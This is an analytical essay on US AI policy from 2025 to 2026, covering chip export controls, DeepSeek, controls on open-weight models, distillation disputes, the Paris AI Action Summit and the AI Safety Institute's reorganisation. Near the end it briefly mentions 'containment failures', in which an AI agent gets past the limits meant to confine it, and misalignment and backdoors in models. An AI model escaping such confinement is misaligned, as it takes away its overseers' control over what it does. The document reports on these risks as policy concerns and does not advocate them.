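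Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the diffusion framework a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, later told Lutnick that overly broad controls would hand markets to foreign competitors, including China. Biden's officials knew that the rule might not last. A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that the 120-day comment period left the rule's final form to Trump.

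DeepSeek released R1 a week after the framework came out, and people with opposite views of chip controls cited it as proof that they were right. Senators Warren and Hawley (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to Lutnick about the "dangerous failures" that had allowed DeepSeek's breakthrough and asked for quick action to fix them. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also thought the controls had fallen short, arguing that DeepSeek had got around them by using chips they did not cover. But it suggested that the government might do better to invest in domestic research, talent and computing power.

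Nvidia responded to the 2022 ban on selling its H100 chip to China by designing the slightly weaker H800, which it could legally sell there. BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher, told a House panel in April 2025 that Chinese companies had a year to buy large numbers of them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The model is therefore good evidence that the first version of the rules had a loophole, but little can be inferred from it about what would happen without one.

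Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, quoted in *Transformer*, argued that hardware controls work with a delay and "haven't had time to bite yet". Companies can train on old chips for years, and a shortage hurts more when each new generation of models needs many more chips than the last. Dean Ball, writing in Lawfare the day after the market fall, also thought R1 did not invalidate the controls.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against chip export controls. It contends that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to innovate, and that they made their gains through better memory management and synthetic data (training material that AI generates), without needing the best chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies with many more chips could use them to build stronger models. The efficiency gains therefore narrow China's gap with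 the United States only if American companies don't adopt them too.

Supporters of the argument about delay can always ask for more time, which weakens it. In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 model and judged it three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That is a small gap after three and a half years of controls, but it is imperfect evidence of whether they work, because smugglers had evaded the rules and Trump had loosened them.

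CAIP wanted the rules enforced, so it had pressed for more money and field agents at BIS. It also endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters build location checks into advanced chips. Allen agreed that BIS needed more money, as did Trump, unusually for a year of budget cuts. In June, after CAIP had closed, Trump requested $303 million for the bureau, partly to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents (Axios, 2025). A later Lawfare article still called BIS "chronically understaffed and underfunded".

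### Export controls on open models

Biden's diffusion framework had exempted open-weight models, and R1 made the exemption look stranger. The United States was trying to keep China from getting the chips to build advanced models while American companies gave some of their models away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argued that this undermined the whole system of controls. Open models had already caused concern before R1. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted Meta's Llama model. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then called for a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models at all, according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024). After R1's release, Senator Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI exports to China and imports from it, including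 open models.

CAIP opposed the idea, despite its fear of powerful models in the wrong hands. CAIP's Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine of the Yale Digital Ethics Center judged open-source policies by six considerations. Three were transparency, faster progress and a wider distribution of power, which open-source advocates cite as benefits. The others were Chinese misuse of American models, hidden "backdoors" in Chinese models, and which country would dominate the field.

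Wilson and Hine (2025), in *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, applied these to four proposals:

| Proposal | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Export controls on all open models | Disruptive, easy to evade and useless against misuse at home |
| Risk assessment of each model before release, with independent checks | The better way to limit misuse |
| Audits of open-source components in products sold to the government | Helpful, but auditors may lack information and the public would rarely see the results |
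| A public, government-funded collection of audits of popular open models | Valuable if auditors can trace where components came from |

The practical objection to export controls is that a company cannot keep a model from China while letting everyone else download it. It would have to verify every user's identity, which would mean the model was no longer open. Anyone determined to get it could still use an intermediary or steal a copy. Wilson and Hine also doubted that the controls would prevent much harm, since China might already have comparable models. They pointed to how quickly Chinese developers were catching up. In June 2024, programmers had built eleven times as many models from Llama as from Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. By December, Llama's lead was only 25%.

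On March 3, CAIP put the argument to a wider audience in a Just Security essay, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. CAIP disagreed with open-source advocates on some points. It wrote that developers had built at least 100,000 models on Llama, but that closed models had usually reached new capabilities first and that outside audits could provide transparency without publishing the weights. It suggested that developers assess each model, release the low-risk ones to everyone and restrict the most dangerous, such as any that could design bioweapons, to vetted researchers.

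This proposal is more sensible than a blanket ban, but it depends on the assessment being right the first time. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, the company cannot withdraw it as it could a closed one, because thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights, and as the Center for AI Safety pointed out, nobody can track how they use them. The proposal also would not have affected R1, because an American law on release decisions would not bind a company in Hangzhou. CAIP could offer only the audits for backdoors as a response to Chinese models.

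The Trump administration did not restrict open models and encouraged American companies to release more of them. By December 2025, Chinese open-weight models had become "unavoidable" in global competition, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Identity checks caused the kind of trouble Wilson and Hine had predicted, though with closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic said this effectively forced it to disable both models for every customer. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that they were offline for 18 days.

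### Trump's chip policy

Trump withdrew the diffusion framework in May 2025. His administration wanted other countries to build on American technology, and around the same time he announced large AI deals with Gulf states. CNAS (2025) described the change as a turn from restricting exports to promoting them. The administration kept controls on China but relaxed them. It first let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. On January 13, 2026, BIS made the more powerful H200 eligible for sale to China. It would now judge license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

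Members of Congress objected the day before the rule came out. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), they argued that the controls Trump was loosening still kept China from making the advanced chips its AI industry needed. By July 2026, three bills to tighten chip controls were reportedly headed for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

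Enforcement remained a problem. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, asked Congress to investigate how many chips Chinese firms had obtained unlawfully, a number he thought was probably significant.

### The dispute over distillation

From the start, people suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights or the chips used to train it, so export controls on weights and chips can fail to prevent it.

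In July 2026, the US government made a similar accusation against another Chinese company, Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied American capabilities through a platform built to avoid detection and had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". He also raised the possibility of adding them to the Entity List, which would restrict what American firms could supply to them.

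Distillation can be legitimate. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington said they had used it on a Google model to make a reasoning model for under $50 in computing costs, as Transformer noted in February 2025, and the Atlantic Council warned against treating the word as a synonym for theft. Whether distillation is illicit depends on how a company got access to the stronger model, and the US government could prosecute the use of fraudulent accounts without restricting a whole class of models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime.

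It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In February 2025, Wilson and Hine reasoned that if Chinese companies can easily distill closed models, American companies add less risk than it seems by releasing open ones.

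## The Paris AI Action Summit and the reported layoffs at the AI Safety Institute

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. It was the third in a series of international meetings on advanced AI, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Trump administration had to explain its AI policy to the rest of the world in Paris, three weeks after Trump took office.

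France changed the summit's size and agenda as well as its name. Britain had admitted 100 people from 30 countries to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. Paris drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted them to discuss investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. Laura Caroli observed in *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the larger crowd made consensus harder but helped France attract money.

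### The declaration and the two refusals

The summit ended with a short "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories wanted AI to be open, trustworthy, good for workers and sustainable for the planet, without a few companies controlling the market. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the text, which applies only to civil uses of AI. The statement mentions safety mostly as one of several qualities that AI should have, and the official copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists "safe" after "human-centric" and "ethical".

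The signatories promised few concrete actions. They planned a platform for AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The International Energy Agency would lead a separate observatory on energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. Either number is about twice the 29 that signed at Bletchley. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

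Downing Street at first said only that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration", in a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson later complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The American government reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A White House official discussed the refusal to sign with NPR only on condition of anonymity, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2025). The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay aligned with Washington.

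### What Vance told the summit

Vice President JD Vance gave his first foreign address at the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four goals from the speech: to make American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and make sure workers benefit. The first three elaborated on the policy of dominance in Executive Order 14179.

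Vance was most specific about Europe. He argued that the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship, and that its privacy law, the GDPR, made it too complicated for small companies to sell their products there. He also warned governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. Like Vance, she talked about optimism and investment, and she said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

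### The pledges, and what Kraus kept of the summit

Macron announced that €109 billion would go into AI in France over the next few years. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, who write a newsletter on French technology, pointed out that most of it would come from private investors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, noted that the largest American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion a year, while nobody knew how many years the French money would be spread over.

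Von der Leyen announced €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of it, and the Commission's new InvestAI initiative was to add the other €50 billion. Both figures the politicians announced were therefore mostly pledges by businesses.

In the farewell issue of *AI Policy Weekly*, Kraus listed the French and European pledges among AI investments. He noted that the EU's plan included €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centers, but did not say how much of either pledge was private money. He did not mention the declaration, the American refusal to sign it, or Vance's speech.

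CAIP was similarly quiet. In October 2024 it had urged the world's AI safety institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI", and Paris was the most public setback to that aim so far. Yet no title on its dated list of publications from February 2025 mentions the declaration or the refusal. CAIP may have seen little to gain from attacking a new administration over a text that barely dealt with catastrophic risks.

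### Two readings of Paris

Wildeford thought the summit had failed at its main job, which was to get governments to agree on what advanced AI might do and to press companies to prepare for it, because no company or country can do this alone. France had signed a declaration at Bletchley that warned of deliberate misuse and of problems in controlling AI, but it dropped that language in Paris. It also relegated the *International AI Safety Report* to a side event, although it was one of about 30 countries that had supported the report. About 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

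The earlier summits had given companies a reason to act. In Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would handle dangerous capabilities, and Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI made new commitments shortly before the Paris summit. The French company Mistral had made the same promise in Seoul but had not published a framework, and Wildeford complained that nobody seemed to care. Voluntary promises depend on embarrassment for enforcement, and the French government had little interest in embarrassing its national champion.

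Wildeford was nevertheless glad that the United States and Britain had refused to sign, because he considered the declaration a set of platitudes that gave too much attention to the electricity used by chatbots. He also agreed with much of Vance's speech, including the warning about excessive regulation. The Future of Life Institute likewise urged countries not to sign. Refusing to sign was therefore not in itself a rejection of AI safety, though Vance's speech made it easy to see it that way.

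Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to Tech Brew (2025), he was worried about misuse by groups other than governments and about risks from AI systems acting on their own. Adamson and Madhani of the Associated Press reported that in his statement he also cited "the need for democracies to keep the lead", which was close to Vance's view.

Adam Thierer welcomed the speech in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda with Paris*. He thought the earlier summits had been pessimistic, with opponents of innovation trying to slow or pause AI, and that Biden had based his policy on fear. He argued that heavy regulation weakens Western companies and leaves the market to authoritarian states, whose technology would do less to protect privacy and free speech. He read Vance's criticism of Europe as an invitation to change course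 and compete alongside the United States.

Thierer's argument is more convincing about European law than about the summits. The EU had passed binding rules, and companies had to pay lawyers to follow them. The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced declarations and voluntary promises, and AI companies kept releasing stronger models after both, so even if the earlier agenda was too fearful, it had not slowed them much. Thierer also presented Vance as breaking with the other participants, but the French hosts had already moved the agenda toward investment.

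The Oxford institute welcomed the move away from "existential threats" toward human rights, sustainability and work, but regretted the two refusals, so its response fits neither camp. People who held this view thought the new concerns were more pressing than the old ones, but Vance dismissed most of the new ones too.

Wildeford also predicted that the consensus on AI, which had changed every year since 2022, would change again by 2026. He was right, as Trump's return to testing frontier models in June 2026 showed.

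### From "safety" to "security"

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy responded on February 14 with a short essay, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It began by explaining that people ordinarily speak of safety when a thing might be faulty, as with aircraft or nuclear plants, and of security when they fear an attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.

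The British institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. CAIP thought this change came about because governments increasingly saw technology as a source of national power, and because some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject in the United States.

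CAIP seemed willing to give up the work on bias, whose merit it called debatable. It was concerned about a third category, accidents. An AI system that runs a water supply or a financial market could fail badly without any attacker. CAIP compared focusing only on misuse to checking the pilot's identity but not the condition of the plane. It did not mind if the United States copied the new name, as long as the US institute kept working on both misuse and accidents.

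The distinction is useful, but CAIP judged the British institute too quickly. The institute continued to study how to keep AI under human control, and in July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Security specialists also doubted the name change would have much effect. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), the AI security executive Chris Sestito said government efforts so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Ethical hackers had already made safety problems part of their security testing.

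Later events support CAIP's broader warning about accidents. By September 2026, Mehta had devoted an episode of *The AI Policy Podcast* to "containment failures", in which an AI agent gets past the limits meant to confine it. These failures can happen without an outside attacker. Rescorla (2026) similarly opened *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* by warning that AI systems "can misbehave badly" even when nobody is trying to make them.

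Security nevertheless proved the easier way to get a government's attention. Before the Trump administration accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it made Anthropic explain how its classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, would keep the model from helping with dangerous requests. Leicht's *Locked Down* described "agonising rounds of negotiation" over what a malicious user might do with the model, the half of the problem that CAIP had expected governments to keep addressing.

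### The threat to the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the American institute within NIST in 2023, in response to Biden's executive order, to develop tests and guidelines for AI. Trump had now revoked that order, and Congress had never formally authorized the institute, although CAIP had asked it to in November 2024. Axios (2025) reported that the institute's staff were not invited to Paris, so the administration's delegation went to the summit without them.

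The following week, news outlets reported that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Probationary employees are new to their jobs and easier to fire than established civil servants. Such a cut affects a new office most because nearly everyone in it is a recent hire. Lawfare cited a warning from Axios that the layoffs could "gut" the institute.

Jason Green-Lowe made this argument on February 19, in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). He said that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risk had only recently come from private companies, and that firing them would save a trivial amount while depriving the government of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological dangers. He urged Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed as commerce secretary the day before, to find out what his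 department did and protect it. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was driving the cuts, had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI and promised to make it "safety-focused" again. Green-Lowe suggested that Musk apply the same principle to NIST.

Quoting Musk was shrewd, but Green-Lowe overstated his case when he called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The institute wrote voluntary guidance and tested models with the companies' cooperation, so its main value was in finding dangers early. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued more modestly in Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive, because it coordinated work that the whole industry needed.

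Republicans in Congress offered little opposition to the planned cuts. Senator Todd Young stressed NIST's importance without directly criticizing them, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said he wasn't worried, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* of February 28. The Hill reported that some employees had been told verbally of their dismissal while a final decision was pending. The figure of 497 refers to planned cuts rather than confirmed job losses, and the institute itself survived.

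### Guidance on misuse, and a new name

While its staff waited to hear about their jobs, the institute was collecting comments on the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it had released on January 15, in Biden's last week as president. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the draft's contents as voluntary best practices.

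CAIP published its response on March 19. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praises the draft, partly because the institute had adopted some of CAIP's earlier suggestions, and proposes five changes:

- Companies should decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure a model's risk.
- NIST should clarify which documents companies ought to share beyond their public reports.
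- Companies should promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.
- Incident reports should cover security breaches as well as confirmed misuse.
- An appendix should give examples of ways to release a model, from restricted access to fully open.

The first change matters most. A company that measures first can set its limit just above the result, especially if it has already spent a lot of money on the model. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder, though the company could still revise the limit later, and voluntary guidance would not prevent that.

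CAIP also asked for a separate document on technical risks such as loss of control and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* had made almost the same request in September 2024, calling misalignment an "equally important" concern. The institute had therefore put misuse first while it still had "Safety" in its name and Biden was president, which weakens the idea that the narrowing began with the British rebranding. Kraus mentioned the comment in issue #67 but did not describe what CAIP had asked for.

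In June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAIP had guessed that "Security" might replace "Safety", but the new name included neither word. The administration had kept a body that could examine advanced models, but presented it as a service to the companies that built them. According to NIST (2025), CAISI would remain part of the agency and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

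That capacity became more valuable in 2026. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the government was "finally regulating AI model deployment — sort of", and the voluntary system Trump set up that June required people who knew how to evaluate a frontier model. If the administration had fired most of the institute's experts in 2025, it would have had to recruit them again a year later, competing with the companies whose models they would test.

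### New Delhi

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering a request to end the summits and work through existing international bodies. The series continued, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Bombourg compared Macron's speech there with his speech in Paris and found that Macron had moved from courting investors to calling for algorithmic transparency and the protection of children. Macron also warned against depending on American or Chinese technology.

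The United States signed the declaration this time, and so did China. The New Delhi text relied on voluntary cooperation and put no binding limits on AI developers, so the administration could sign it without giving up the position Vance had taken in Paris.
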